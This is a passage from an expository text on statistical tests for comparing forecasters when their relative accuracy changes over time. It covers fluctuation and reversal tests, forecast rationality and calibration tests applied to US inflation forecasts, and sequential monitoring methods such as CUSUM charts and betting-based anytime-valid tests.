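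Rossi compared the random walk and interest parity as forecasters of monthly changes in the pound–dollar rate, using data that start in 1973. The average loss was 0.0245 for the random walk and 0.0249 for interest parity. The article calls these mean squared errors, but they are almost certainly root mean squared errors. A mean squared error of 0.0245 would imply a typical miss of about 16 percent in a month, which is larger than any change in Rossi's plot of the data. As root mean squared errors, the figures imply typical misses of about 2.5 percent, and interest parity's mean squared error is only about 3 percent larger than the random walk's.

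Tests of average performance found no significant difference between the two models. The fluctuation test found that interest parity predicted significantly better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards. Someone in 1990 who looked only at the previous few years might have chosen interest parity just as its advantage ended.

Rossi also applied the fluctuation test to the equity premium, using yearly American data and six predictors, including the ratio of companies' book value to their market value and the gap between the yields of risky and safe corporate bonds. No predictor beat the historical average at any time. Five of the six beat a random walk for limited periods, and the bond-yield gap did best in the 1950s. All six were compared with the same random walk, so a decade in which it forecast badly would make several predictors look good at once.

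Rossi quotes the economist Allan Timmermann's explanation for why such "pockets of predictability" would be short-lived. Once a method starts to work, other investors adopt it, and their trading moves prices until the method no longer predicts them. If that is right, a fluctuation test will find the pocket only after it has ended.

### When a reversal inflates its own standard error

Martins and Perron (2016), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, found a serious problem with both tests. Giacomini and Rossi's theory calls for a robust variance estimate, as it does for the breakdown test, but in their simulations and exchange-rate application they assumed that the loss differences were uncorrelated and used the simple variance.

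That assumption can produce many false alarms. Martins and Perron simulated equally good forecasters whose loss differences had a correlation of 0.75 from one month to the next. With an estimator that included too few covariances, all the tests gave false alarms nearly 70 percent of the time. When they chose the number of covariances from the data, the false-alarm rate of Giacomini and Rossi's tests fell to between 5 and 10 percent.

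With the robust estimate, however, a reversal is much harder to detect, because the estimator counts it as correlation between months, as it did with the large breaks in Perron and Yamamoto's simulations. In the running example, the usual estimator with a bandwidth of 5, a common default for 100 observations, gives declining weights to the covariances at lags of up to four months. This raises the estimated variance from 0.65 to about 1.25, which lowers the peak of the fluctuation path from 2.72 to 1.96.

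A bigger reversal doesn't solve this, because the estimated standard deviation grows with it. As the gap between the forecasters grows, the peak approaches about 2.5 and stays below the boundary of 3.012. With the same estimator, the one-time reversal statistic is still 12.8 in the example, so that test would usually reject.

Martins and Perron measured the effect by repeating Giacomini and Rossi's simulations. One model predicts the outcome from a variable x, with a slope estimated from a rolling window, and the other always predicts zero. The true slope changes sign either one third or two thirds of the way through the forecasts. The table gives the highest detection rate each test reached across all sizes of change. The last column is for a test that Martins and Perron recommend instead.

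| Change, fluctuation window | Fluctuation test | One-time reversal test | UDmax test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third through, 30% of forecasts | about 90% | about 60% | close to 100% |
| One third through, 70% of forecasts | about 37% | about 55% | close to 100% |
| Two thirds through, 30% of forecasts | about 85%, falling to 70% for larger changes | just under 100% | close to 100% |
| Two thirds through, 70% of forecasts | about 15% | just under 100% | close to 100% |

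The UDmax test checks for up to five changes in the average loss difference. Perron and Yamamoto used the same kind of test on a single forecaster's losses. The test estimates the variance after subtracting a separate average from each segment, so the reversal doesn't count as noise. In the running example, the sup-Wald test, which is the version for a single change, gives a statistic of about 33 against a threshold of 8.85.

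These tests can't detect a forecaster who is always better by the same amount, because the average difference in accuracy never changes. Martins and Perron therefore suggest testing for a change first and, if none is found, using a test of average accuracy such as Giacomini and White's. They put the false-alarm rate of this sequence at slightly under 5 percent (0.95 × 0.05), but that counts only false alarms from the second test. Adding the first test's 5 percent brings the total to nearly 10 percent. An analyst who wants 5 percent overall can run each test at about 2.5 percent.

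When Martins and Perron repeated Giacomini and Rossi's exchange-rate comparisons with the robust estimate, the results for the German mark, which had included one significant rejection, were no longer significant. The results for the pound depended on how they measured the loss difference. Interest parity includes the random walk as a special case, so a forecaster who uses it has extra coefficients to estimate. If y is the actual change in the exchange rate and f is interest parity's forecast, the random walk's squared error minus interest parity's is

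y² − (y − f)² = 2yf − f²

If the exchange rate is unpredictable, yf averages zero and the difference averages −f², which penalizes any nonzero forecast. Todd Clark and Kenneth West's adjustment adds f² back, leaving 2yf. This adjusted measure is positive when the forecasts tend to have the right sign, so it can be positive even for a model whose forecasts are less accurate than the random walk's.

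With unadjusted losses, the fluctuation test for the pound was barely significant in favour of the random walk. With adjusted losses, it was barely significant in favour of interest parity, while the sup-Wald and UDmax tests found a change significant at the 1 percent level. Martins and Perron dated this change to September 1990. The adjusted loss difference averaged 0.0002 in interest parity's favour before then and 0.00004 against it afterwards.

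They then tested the years before the change on their own and obtained a t-statistic of only 0.33, so they concluded that interest parity was not significantly better in any part of the record. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the change is highly significant, because a t-statistic of 0.33 implies a standard error of about 0.0006 for the earlier average, more than twice the size of the change. Their article doesn't explain the discrepancy. On this evidence, the case that interest parity ever beat the random walk for the pound is weak, and Rossi's finding for the mid-1980s needs the same check with a variance estimate that allows for both correlation and a reversal.

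### Testing the average when the ranking is unstable

A user may still want to know who was better on average, even if the ranking changed. For example, a central bank that has paid two forecasting firms for ten years may want to know which was the better purchase. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* that the Diebold–Mariano test is too conservative when the expected loss difference varies over time. As the record gets longer, the test's variance estimate grows without limit and its false-alarm rate approaches zero. This also makes real differences harder to detect.

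In the running example, the two forecasters are equally good on average, so a 5 percent test should reject 5 percent of the time. With the estimated variance of 1.25, it rejects about 0.2 percent of the time. If A's advantage in the first half were only 0.2 and B's in the second half were 0.6, B would be better by 0.2 on average. The test would then detect B's advantage about 82 percent of the time with the correct variance, but only about 39 percent with the inflated estimate.

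Harvey and colleagues subtract a local average from each loss difference, instead of the overall average, before estimating the variance, so a reversal has little effect on the estimate. In large samples, the modified test has the same false-alarm rate and power as the original test has when the ranking is stable. The same estimate should work in the denominator of the fluctuation statistic, since the average does not change under that test's null hypothesis. In short records, though, a local average also removes some genuine slow variation, which would make the standard error too small and raise the false-alarm rate.

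### Changing volatility

The boundaries also assume that the noise in the loss differences is about equally large in every long stretch of the record. Suppose two forecasters are equally good throughout, but the standard deviation of the noise is 0.7 for 70 months and 2.1 in a crisis that covers the last 30. The standard deviation estimated from the full record is about 1.29, so during the crisis the fluctuation statistic varies by chance about 1.6 times as much as the boundary assumes. The single window that covers the crisis then crosses the boundary of 3.012 about 6 percent of the time instead of 0.3 percent, which already exceeds the 5 percent false-alarm rate intended for the whole record. In the calm months, the statistic is too small, and a real advantage of 0.4 would produce a peak of only 1.7, well below the boundary.

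Giacomini and Rossi give a remedy in an appendix to the 2007 draft. The analyst multiplies each loss difference by a random number drawn from a standard normal distribution, recomputes the path, and repeats this many times. Neither forecaster is systematically better in the simulated paths, but these paths are volatile in the same months as the real one, so they show how far a path strays by chance in this record. The analyst uses them instead of the table to set the boundary. The draft includes no simulations of how well this works in short records.

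Another approach, from Smetanina's *Forecast Evaluation Tests* (2018), directly estimates how the average and variance of the loss differences change over time, without assuming a particular pattern such as a single break. It then uses these estimates to compare the forecasters. *Forecast evaluation tests a new approach*, which presents the same method, stresses that the method uses the whole series of losses, so the result doesn't depend on where the analyst divides the record.

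Smetanina also addresses which forecaster to use next, a question the fluctuation test leaves open. A forecaster who was better on average may not be better now, so the method estimates the probability that each forecaster will have the lower loss in the next period. At the end of the running example, B is better by 0.4 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.7. If the noise is normal and nothing changes, B has about a 72 percent chance of beating A next month. Someone who relied on the average over the whole record would estimate 50 percent.

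### Brief, extreme shocks

A reversal that lasts for years gives a moving window enough observations to average, but a crisis may last only two or three quarters. Its losses can also be so large that they distort every test that includes them. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2026), in *Comparing predictive ability in the presence of instability over a very short time*, prove that a single enormous loss difference pushes the Diebold–Mariano statistic towards 1 or −1, whatever the other observations are.

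Suppose one loss difference in 80 quarters is a huge number D and the rest are negligible. The average is about D/80. The variance is about D²/80, so the standard error of the average is about √(D²/80)/√80, which is also D/80. The ratio of the average to its standard error is about 1 however large D is, so the test doesn't reject. This happens even if one forecaster was reliably better in the other 79 quarters, because the shock makes the standard error too large for that advantage to show.

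Moving windows can miss a shock that lasts one quarter, however large it is. In a sample of 80 quarters, the fluctuation statistic for a window of w quarters containing the shock approaches √(80/w) as the shock grows. This limit is 3.16 for a window of 8 quarters, below the boundary of 3.393, and 1.83 for a window of 24 quarters, below the boundary of 3.012. If three consecutive quarters are equally extreme, the figures are about 3.8 and 2.2 with a bandwidth of 3, so only the 8-quarter window detects the shock.

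The COVID-19 recession shows the effect in real data. Iacone and colleagues compared two "nowcasts" (estimates of the current quarter's figure before statisticians publish it) of American nominal GDP. One was the median answer in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and the other assumed no growth since the previous quarter. The errors below are root mean squared errors in percentage points.

| | 2000 to 2019 | 2000 to third quarter of 2020 |
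|---|---|---|
| Survey error | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| No-growth error | 1.29 | 1.94 |
| Diebold–Mariano statistic (threshold about 2.26 in size) | −5.76 | −1.75 |
| Fluctuation statistic, 30% window (boundary 3.012) | −5.41 | −2.38 |
| Fluctuation statistic, 10% window (boundary 3.393) | −4.80 | −3.72 |

Negative statistics favour the survey. Including the three quarters of 2020 increased its advantage over the no-growth forecast, because the survey tracked the collapse and the rebound fairly well. Yet the Diebold–Mariano test and the 30 percent fluctuation test, which had clearly rejected equal accuracy without those quarters, no longer did so. Iacone and colleagues deliberately chose a weak rival so that any reasonable test ought to reject, and they note that the problem will be smaller in less extreme cases.

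The threshold of 2.26, instead of 1.96, comes from a refinement for short records. The analyst includes covariances over more quarters and raises the threshold to allow for the less precise variance estimate. In simulations with 80 observations and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring loss differences, this refinement reduced the Diebold–Mariano test's false-alarm rate from 11.8 to 7.0 percent. No such adjustment was available for the fluctuation test, which had a false-alarm rate of 14.5 percent with a 30 percent window and 7.2 percent with a 10 percent window.

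For brief shocks, Iacone and colleagues propose two tests that don't rely on averages. The S test, which adapts a method by the econometrician Donald Andrews, applies when the analyst knows the date of the shock. It measures how far the loss differences in the suspect quarters are from the usual level, then does the same for the other quarters. The test rejects if the suspect quarters are more extreme than 95 percent of the others.

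The MAX procedure applies when the date of a change is unknown. The analyst splits the record into an early period, assumed to be stable, and a later period to monitor, then checks whether the largest squared loss difference falls in the later period. If nothing changed, the largest of 83 values is about equally likely to fall anywhere in the record, so the probability that it is among the last three is about 3/83, or 3.6 percent. For the GDP nowcasts, the largest squared difference was 96.8 in 2020 and 6.0 in the twenty years before.

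The S test also rejected, both when it ignored correlation between quarters and when it estimated that correlation only from the quarters before the shock. Andrews's original version instead weights the suspect quarters by covariances estimated from the whole record, including the shock. That gave a statistic of 0.21 against a threshold of 1.92, so it missed one of the largest shocks in the history of the series. Both tests are also meant to detect only changes in the gap between forecasters. In simulations where one forecaster was better by the same amount in every quarter, they rejected only about 5 percent of the time, the same as if the forecasters had been equally good.

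Iacone and colleagues recommend examining short periods of extreme instability separately from the main comparison. This restores the power to detect ordinary differences, but the excluded quarters are often the ones when a good forecast matters most. In the GDP example, leaving out 2020 hides the survey's best performance relative to its rival. Excluding quarters also gives the analyst another choice that could favour one forecaster, like the choice of window. Analysts can avoid most of that risk by setting the exclusion rule before seeing the losses and reporting the results with and without the excluded quarters.

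## Bias that cancels out over a long record

The breakdown and fluctuation tests can miss a biased forecaster, and so can a simple check for bias if the bias changes direction. Suppose an economist's inflation forecasts are half a point too low for ten years and half a point too high for the next ten. The average squared error is the same in both decades, and the average error over the twenty years is zero.

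### Errors that nobody could have predicted

Economists call a forecaster rational if nothing the forecaster knew when making a forecast, including the forecast itself, would have helped predict its error. If errors tended to be positive when unemployment was low, for example, the forecaster could have done better by raising the forecast a little in those months. When forecasts look several periods ahead, one surprise can affect several overlapping forecasts, so a rational forecaster's neighbouring errors may still be correlated, but errors from forecasts that don't overlap must be uncorrelated.

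This definition suits squared-error loss, for which the best forecast is the expected outcome. A central bank with the linex loss described earlier should forecast inflation above its expected value, so a standard test of rationality would wrongly treat this deliberate bias as evidence of irrationality.

Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed the usual test in 1969. The analyst runs a regression of the errors on the forecasts:

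forecast error = α + β × forecast + noise

If the forecaster is rational, α and β are both zero. The regression often appears with the outcome on the left, and then the intercept should be 0 and the slope, 1 + β, should be 1.

If β is zero and α is 0.5, inflation turns out half a point above the forecast on average, whatever the forecast was. A nonzero β means that the average error depends on the forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicts 2 percent inflation half the time and 6 percent the other half, and inflation averages 3 percent after the low forecasts and 5 percent after the high ones. The errors average +1 and −1, so there is no overall bias, but α is 2 and β is −0.5. The forecasts are too extreme, and 2 plus half of each forecast would be more accurate.

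The analyst uses a Wald statistic to test both coefficients jointly. It measures how far the pair is from zero relative to its sampling uncertainty. With a long record, the 5 percent threshold is 5.99. Adding variables the forecaster knew, such as unemployment, makes the test more demanding.

In an example from Rossi, a forecaster always predicts that a country's output will grow at its average rate. The errors are positive in expansions and negative in recessions, so they can average zero over the whole record even though the forecast was poor in both. Because the forecast never changes, the regression can't separate α from β, and the analyst can test only for bias.

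### The same regression in moving windows

Rossi and Sekhposyan's fluctuation rationality test adapts the Mincer–Zarnowitz test to records in which the bias may change. The figures below come from their 2014 working paper, *Forecast Rationality Tests in the Presence of Instabilities*. The published article (Rossi and Sekhposyan, 2016) has the same title.

1. Choose a window, such as 60 quarters.
2. Run the regression on the first window and compute the Wald statistic for α = β = 0.
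3. Move the window forward one quarter and repeat until the end of the record.
4. Take the largest statistic and reject rationality if it exceeds a threshold that allows for the search.

For surveys and judgemental forecasts, the threshold for both coefficients is about 12.8 if the window covers 30 percent of the record and 10.9 if it covers 40 percent. For forecasts from an estimated model, uncertainty in the model's coefficients can affect the statistic differently at different dates, so the analyst may have to simulate a threshold for each case.

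The windowed test uses fewer observations at a time, so it has less power when the bias is constant. Rossi and Sekhposyan simulated a series containing a constant that the forecasting model left out, with about 100 forecasts and a window of 60. When the constant was as large as the standard deviation of the noise and never changed, the full-record test for bias detected it 90 percent of the time and the windowed test 57 percent. When the constant changed sign after 45 forecasts, the full-record test detected a problem 0.3 percent of the time and the windowed test 19 percent. When the sign-changing constant was five times as large and the tests instead checked whether the forecasts predicted the errors, the windowed test detected a problem 97 percent of the time and the full-record test never did.

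### Forty years of inflation forecasts

Rossi and Sekhposyan applied the test to forecasts of American inflation from 1968 to 2008. One set came from the staff of the Federal Reserve, which prepares forecasts before each policy meeting and publishes them about five years later. Another was the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Rossi and Sekhposyan compared both with early published inflation figures, so that later revisions to the data would not count as forecast errors.

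Both sets of forecasts were too low in the 1970s, when oil prices jumped repeatedly. They were too high for most of the 1980s and 1990s, as the Federal Reserve brought inflation down more than forecasters expected. Rossi's 2021 survey dates the switch to 1980 in one passage and to around 1990 in another, but the earlier date matches her paper with Sekhposyan.

For forecasts two quarters ahead, Rossi reports full-record p-values of 0.81 for the Federal Reserve and 0.80 for the survey, which give no evidence against rationality. The windowed test, however, rejects rationality for both. In an influential 2000 article, Christina Romer and David Romer also used full-record tests and found no evidence against the rationality of the Federal Reserve's forecasts.

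The table gives Rossi and Sekhposyan's own statistics at the same horizon. The 5 percent threshold is 5.99 for the full record and between about 11 and 13 for the windows.

| Forecaster | Record starts | Full-record statistic | Largest windowed statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve staff | 1968 | 0.42 | 46.89 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1968 | 0.30 | 66.35 |
| Blue Chip Economic Indicators | 1980 | 16.10 | 51.98 |

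Blue Chip, a monthly survey of about 50 business economists, fails even the ordinary test, but its members were not obviously worse forecasters. Its record starts in 1980, so it leaves out the decade of forecasts that were too low, which would have offset the later errors. Its average squared error is the lowest of the three, at 1.55 against 2.28 for the Federal Reserve. Rossi and Sekhposyan attribute this mostly to the different period.

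The windows are themselves long enough to hide some of the bias. Rossi and Sekhposyan say that the Federal Reserve passes the full-record test mainly because its early forecasts were good. But the first 60-quarter window runs from 1968 to 1983, so it mixes a period when forecasts were too low with the start of a period when they were too high. When they shortened the window to 25 quarters, the test rejected rationality earlier in the sample and picked up the errors of the 1970s. They recommend trying several window lengths, although the test's threshold doesn't correct for choosing among them.

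Correlation is less of a problem for errors than it was for loss differences, because a rational forecaster's errors can be correlated only while the forecasts overlap. Errors that stay on one side of zero for years are therefore evidence against rationality. The estimated variance would also have to be about four times too small for the Federal Reserve's statistic of 46.89 to be due to chance.

### Whether the forecasters were at fault

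A rejection means that the errors in some window were predictable in hindsight, though forecasters at the time might not have been able to predict them. If inflation occasionally moves to a new level, forecasters need time to tell a lasting change from a few odd quarters. Rossi and Sekhposyan accept that forecasts will look irrational while forecasters learn. They also suggest the forecasters may have been aiming at a different measure, such as inflation without food and energy prices.

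Errors can be predictable within a window even when forecasters know everything relevant. *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts* (Hajdini and Kurmann, 2024) studies models in which this happens. Suppose inflation is normally 2 percent, but each quarter there is a 10 percent chance that it will be 8 percent. The best forecast is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6 percent, which is 0.6 points too high in every quarter without a jump. A window without jumps therefore shows a steady bias, even though the forecaster made no mistake.

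Forecasters in the 1980s could have defended themselves this way because high inflation was still recent, but the defence weakens as time passes without a jump. If the chance of a jump were 10 percent a quarter, the chance of going 60 quarters without one would be only about 0.2 percent.

According to a summary of the working paper *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, they do not, and their errors are compatible with rational behaviour because of structural change that nobody could have foreseen. In *Fiscal Forecasting Rationality Among Expert Forecasters*, Chocobar, Claeys and Poplawski-Ribeiro drew on the fluctuation rationality test to study individual experts' forecasts of government budget balances in four countries between 1993 and 2023. They found behaviour consistent with noisy information, a theory in which forecasters see the state of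 the economy imprecisely.

A bias that changes sign is hard to correct. A user who noticed that the forecasts of the 1970s were typically a point too low, and added a point to every later forecast, would have made the forecasts of the 1980s worse.

The same regression can show whether one forecaster knew something that another did not. Rossi and Sekhposyan regressed private forecasters' errors on both the private forecasts and the Federal Reserve's. The Federal Reserve's forecasts helped predict the errors of the Survey of Professional Forecasters at every horizon, but most of the evidence came from the early part of the sample, and the advantage faded after 2003. Private forecasters couldn't see the Federal Reserve's forecasts at the time, so this doesn't make them irrational.

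### Calibration over time

A forecast can also be a probability, such as a 60 percent chance that inflation will rise next month. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, inflation should rise in about 60 percent of the months with a 60 percent forecast. If the outcome is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the forecast error is the outcome minus the stated probability, and calibration means the errors average zero at each stated probability.

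Calibration can also fail in opposite directions at different times. Suppose a forecaster says 60 percent 100 times.

| | First 50 forecasts | Last 50 forecasts | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Times the event happened | 40 (80%) | 20 (40%) | 60 (60%) |
| Average error | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |

The forecaster looks perfectly calibrated over the whole record but was miscalibrated in both halves. Someone who trusted the record and bet on the event at even odds in the second half would have expected to gain 20 cents per dollar bet, but would have lost 20 cents instead.

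A windowed test can detect this bias if the record is long enough. For a calibrated forecaster, the average of 50 such errors has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 0.069. The average error in each half is therefore 2.9 standard errors from zero. Squared, that is 8.3, just above Rossi and Sekhposyan's threshold of 8.1 for a test of bias alone with a window of half the record.

If the true frequencies were 80 and 40 percent, the first and last windows alone would give about an 82 percent chance of a rejection. With 25 forecasts in each half instead of 50, the chance would be about 44 percent. Both figures assume that the outcomes were independent and the analyst happened to choose a window as long as each period.

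Most forecasters state many different probabilities, so sorting their forecasts by both probability and date leaves few in each group. With five forecasts of 60 percent in a group, the standard error is 0.22, so even a frequency of 80 percent would not be surprising. The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression avoids this problem by fitting one line to all the probabilities. Suppose events happen 30 percent of the time after forecasts of 10 percent, and 70 percent of the time after forecasts of 90 percent. If the forecaster uses both equally often, the average error is zero, but α is 0.25 and β is −0.5, which is the pattern of an overconfident forecaster.

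A straight line can miss errors that follow a curve. Suppose a forecaster makes equal numbers of 20, 50 and 80 percent forecasts, and the events happen 30, 30 and 90 percent of the time, respectively. The errors are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1, so both α and β are zero, although the forecaster is wrong at every level. Rossi also lists calibration tests for forecasts of a whole range of outcomes, including one designed for unstable conditions.

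### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose inflation rises in 60 percent of months. A forecaster who says 60 percent every month is calibrated for as long as that rate holds, so a windowed calibration test will reject only by chance. Another forecaster says 90 percent in half of the months and 30 percent in the rest, and inflation rises as often as forecast in each group. This forecaster is calibrated too, but a user can also tell from the forecasts which months are more likely to see a rise. The average squared error is 0.24 for the first forecaster and 0.15 for the second, so comparing their losses shows a difference that a calibration test does not detect.

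The same is true of forecasts in percentage points. Somebody who always predicts the true average change in inflation has errors that average zero and have no relationship with the forecast. If unemployment helps to predict inflation, it will also predict these errors, so adding it to the regression will show that the forecaster ignored it. This works only for information the auditor thinks to include. If no available variable helps, as may be the case for monthly exchange rates, the uninformative forecast is rational and the best anyone can make.

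## Testing again and again as results arrive

All the tests so far examine a finished record once. Someone who relies on a forecaster gets a new result every month and wants to learn of a breakdown soon after it begins. They could rerun a test each month, but every rerun adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Why repeated tests go wrong

Medical statisticians met this problem in clinical trials, where researchers look at the results before the trial is over. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, describe a two-page note in which McPherson measured its size. Ten tests on accumulating data, each at the 5 percent level, raise the false-alarm rate to nearly 20 percent. The rate would be 40 percent if the tests were independent, but each test shares most of its data with the one before. Running each of the ten tests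 at 1.07 percent brings the overall rate back to 5 percent. McPherson also wanted the trial's protocol to state the number and timing of the tests.

A forecaster in regular use may be tested indefinitely, with no planned final test. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, point out that an ordinary test repeated whenever new data arrive will, with probability one, eventually signal a break that never happened. The test statistic is a sum divided by the square root of the number of terms. When a record grows from 100 to 1,000 months, the first 100 months contribute only a tenth of the new statistic's variance, so the new statistic is almost a fresh random draw. If the record grows without end, there will be endlessly many such draws, and eventually one will exceed 1.96.

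The fluctuation test's boundary corrects for checking many windows in one finished record, but not for running the test again next month. The test is also slow to show a change, because the latest value on a centred path is dated half a window in the past. Plotting each value at the end of its window would change the date without adding any data.

A variant of the earlier example shows the delay. Forecasters A and B are equally good until some month, after which B is better by 0.4 a month. The monthly noise in the loss difference has a known standard deviation of 0.7. The expected path of the test statistic reaches the boundary of 3.012 only when 29 of the 30 months in the window fall after the change.

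### A threshold that rises with the record

Giacomini and Rossi's 2007 draft contains a third test, designed for this situation. Suppose the two forecasters were equally good on average over a historical record of T months. In every later month t, the analyst computes

J(t) = (sum of all loss differences up to month t) / (σ̂ × √t)

and rejects equal accuracy if J(t) is larger in size than

√(r² + ln(t/T))

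with r = 2.7955 for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and 2.5003 for 10 percent. At the start of monitoring the 5 percent threshold is 2.80. It is 2.92 when the record has doubled, 3.18 when it is ten times as long and 3.52 when it is a hundred times as long. The sign of J(t) shows which forecaster is better.

The draft states the test for models that the analyst re-estimates every month and compares by how well they fit the whole record. The same threshold works for a list of forecast losses if the running sum of the loss differences behaves like a random walk in long records, the property the proof uses. The abstract of the 2010 article doesn't mention this test.

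In a long record, the probability that the statistic ever crosses the threshold when nothing has changed is

2 × [1 − Φ(r) + r × φ(r)]

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. With r = 2.7955, the part without φ comes to 0.5 percent, which is the chance of a false alarm at the first look. The other 4.5 percent covers the entire future. A single test with a threshold of 1.96 would use up the whole 5 percent at once. The threshold has to keep rising because the statistic would eventually exceed any fixed level, and the logarithm rises faster than the largest chance swings do.

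J(t) includes every month since the record began, so a long period with no difference dilutes a new one. Suppose T is 50 and B becomes better by 0.4 right after month 50. The expected statistic passes the threshold 52 months later. The delay is 82 months if the change comes after month 150, and 143 months if it comes after month 500.

The test is even worse at detecting a reversal. In the original example, where A was better by 0.4 for the first 50 months, the test would usually show A to be the better forecaster at month 50. The sum would return to zero only around month 100, so the statistic would still favour A for about four years after B took the lead. The variance estimate also covers the whole record, so a reversal inflates it, as in the fluctuation test.

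### Watching coefficients, and adding up errors

Giacomini and Rossi derived their threshold from a result by Chu and colleagues, who were monitoring the coefficients of a single regression. Chu and colleagues proposed two procedures, both of which control the false-alarm rate in large samples, however long monitoring continues.

In fluctuation monitoring, the analyst re-estimates the coefficients with each new observation and compares them with the historical estimates. If the historical slope on unemployment was −0.44 and the updated estimate drifts towards −0.30, the gap eventually crosses a boundary. The similarly named fluctuation test instead compares two forecasters.

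In cumulative sum (CUSUM) monitoring, the analyst adds up the model's one-month-ahead forecast errors, each divided by its standard deviation. If the model still holds, positive and negative errors offset each other and the sum wanders around zero. If forecasts become too low by 0.3 standard deviations every month, the sum climbs by 0.3 a month until it crosses its boundary. Because the sum responds to bias, it can miss errors that become larger in both directions. To detect a forecast breakdown, the analyst has to add up surprise losses instead.

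Chu and colleagues found that the speed of detection depends on the size of the change, the amount of noise and the date of the break. The date matters because the updated estimates still include all the old data. Leisch, Hornik and Kuan (2000) used estimates from a moving window instead, which did better in their simulations when the change came late.

The CUSUM chart is older than its use in econometrics. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) traces the monitoring of deployed language models back to a 1954 article by E. S. Page, the statistician who introduced the chart for checking industrial output. In Page's version, the sum can't fall below zero:

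C(t) = the larger of 0 and C(t − 1) + loss difference − k

The analyst raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. The allowance k is usually half the smallest change worth detecting, so k is 0.2 for a change of 0.4. While the forecasters are equally good, C loses 0.2 in an average month and keeps returning to zero. Once B is better by 0.4, C gains 0.2 a month on average.

Because the chart keeps returning to zero, a long quiet period does not delay detection of a later change. With h = 5.5, a standard approximation for independent, normal noise gives an average delay of about 25 months, whether the change comes after month 50 or month 500. The same approximation gives an average of one false alarm per 1,000 months, so the chance of at least one in 500 quiet months is about 40 percent. The chart limits the rate of false alarms, unlike the rising threshold, which limits the probability of ever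 having one.

### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

Anytime-valid methods also limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and many do so without relying on large samples. They treat the null hypothesis as the claim that no gambler can expect to make money in a certain betting game.

Suppose the loss difference is always +0.5 or −0.5, with a positive difference favouring B. A gambler starts with $1 and stakes 40 percent of it each month on B. The money grows by 40 percent when B does better and shrinks by 40 percent when A does. If the forecasters are equally good, each result is equally likely, so the gambler expects to have $1 at every future date. If B does better in 70 percent of months, the logarithm of the money grows on average by

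0.7 × ln(1.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.6) = 0.082

a month, and the gambler typically reaches $20 after about 36 months.

The analyst rejects equal accuracy when the money reaches $20. In 1939, the French mathematician Jean Ville proved that the probability of ever reaching 1/α dollars in such a game is at most α, which is 5 percent for $20. If the probability were higher, a gambler who stopped at $20 would expect to leave with more than the $1 they started with, but no rule for when to stop can make a fair game profitable. The 5 percent limit therefore holds even if the analyst checks the results every day, stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, or continues past a planned stopping point.

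The size of the stake affects only the test's power. In this example, a 20 percent stake takes about 49 months to reach $20. An 80 percent stake typically loses money even though B is better, because one bad month cancels about 2.7 good ones, and there are only about 2.3 good months for each bad one. Since nobody knows the right stake in advance, statisticians usually split the initial dollar among many stakes and add up the results.

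Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, apply this idea to two forecasters whose relative accuracy may change over time. They require losses with known upper and lower limits, and make no assumption about how the outcomes or forecasts behave. For each stake λ, the evidence that B is better after t forecasts is

exp(λ × sum of loss differences − penalty(λ) × V)

where V is the sum of squared gaps between each loss difference and a prediction of it made beforehand, such as the average so far. More erratic differences raise V, so a given lead counts for less. Choe and Ramdas also turn the evidence around to get a confidence sequence, a range for the average difference to date that contains the true value at every date at once, with a probability of at least 95 percent.

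Their null hypothesis concerns average performance. Other researchers had built a betting test of the stricter claim that one forecaster is never better than the other. That claim is easier to reject, but its rejection is harder to interpret. Suppose A is worse than B by 1 on six days of the week and better by 0.1 on Sundays. A powerful test would reject the claim that A is never better, and a careless reader might conclude that A is the forecaster to use, though A is worse on average.

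Choe and Ramdas compared their ranges with an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval recomputed after every outcome, using simulated histories of 10,000 forecasts with several abrupt changes. The share of histories in which the ordinary interval had missed the true value at least once rose far above 5 percent and kept rising. Their ranges never missed, so they were wider than necessary.

They then compared the probabilities published by the website FiveThirtyEight with those implied by Las Vegas betting odds for all 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. By the end, the odds had the lower average squared error, by between 0.0006 and 0.0027. The evidence was 2,979 against a threshold of 40 (twice the usual 20, because the test covers both directions). But the difference was so small that the range clearly favored the odds only from about the 10,000th game, four seasons in.

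Evidence that one forecaster is better can also weaken as more results arrive. In a comparison of methods for adjusting rain forecasts at Brussels airport, one method was already significantly better than a rival in 2012, but the difference was not significant from late 2012 to late 2015, then became significant again in 2016. The method in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* works less well for forecasts made several periods ahead, and Choe and Ramdas call finding a more powerful method for them a challenging open problem. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends their approach from two forecasters to many and applies it to predictions of COVID-19 deaths and wind gusts.

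### Watching a deployed model

A company that uses a machine-learning model faces the question every day of whether the model's track record still holds. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives a test that can run for as long as the model is in use.

1. Measure the model's average loss on labelled data that resemble the training data but were not used in training, and compute an upper limit for the expected loss.
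2. After each new outcome, compute a lower limit for the average expected loss since deployment, using a method that is valid at all times.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points of accuracy.

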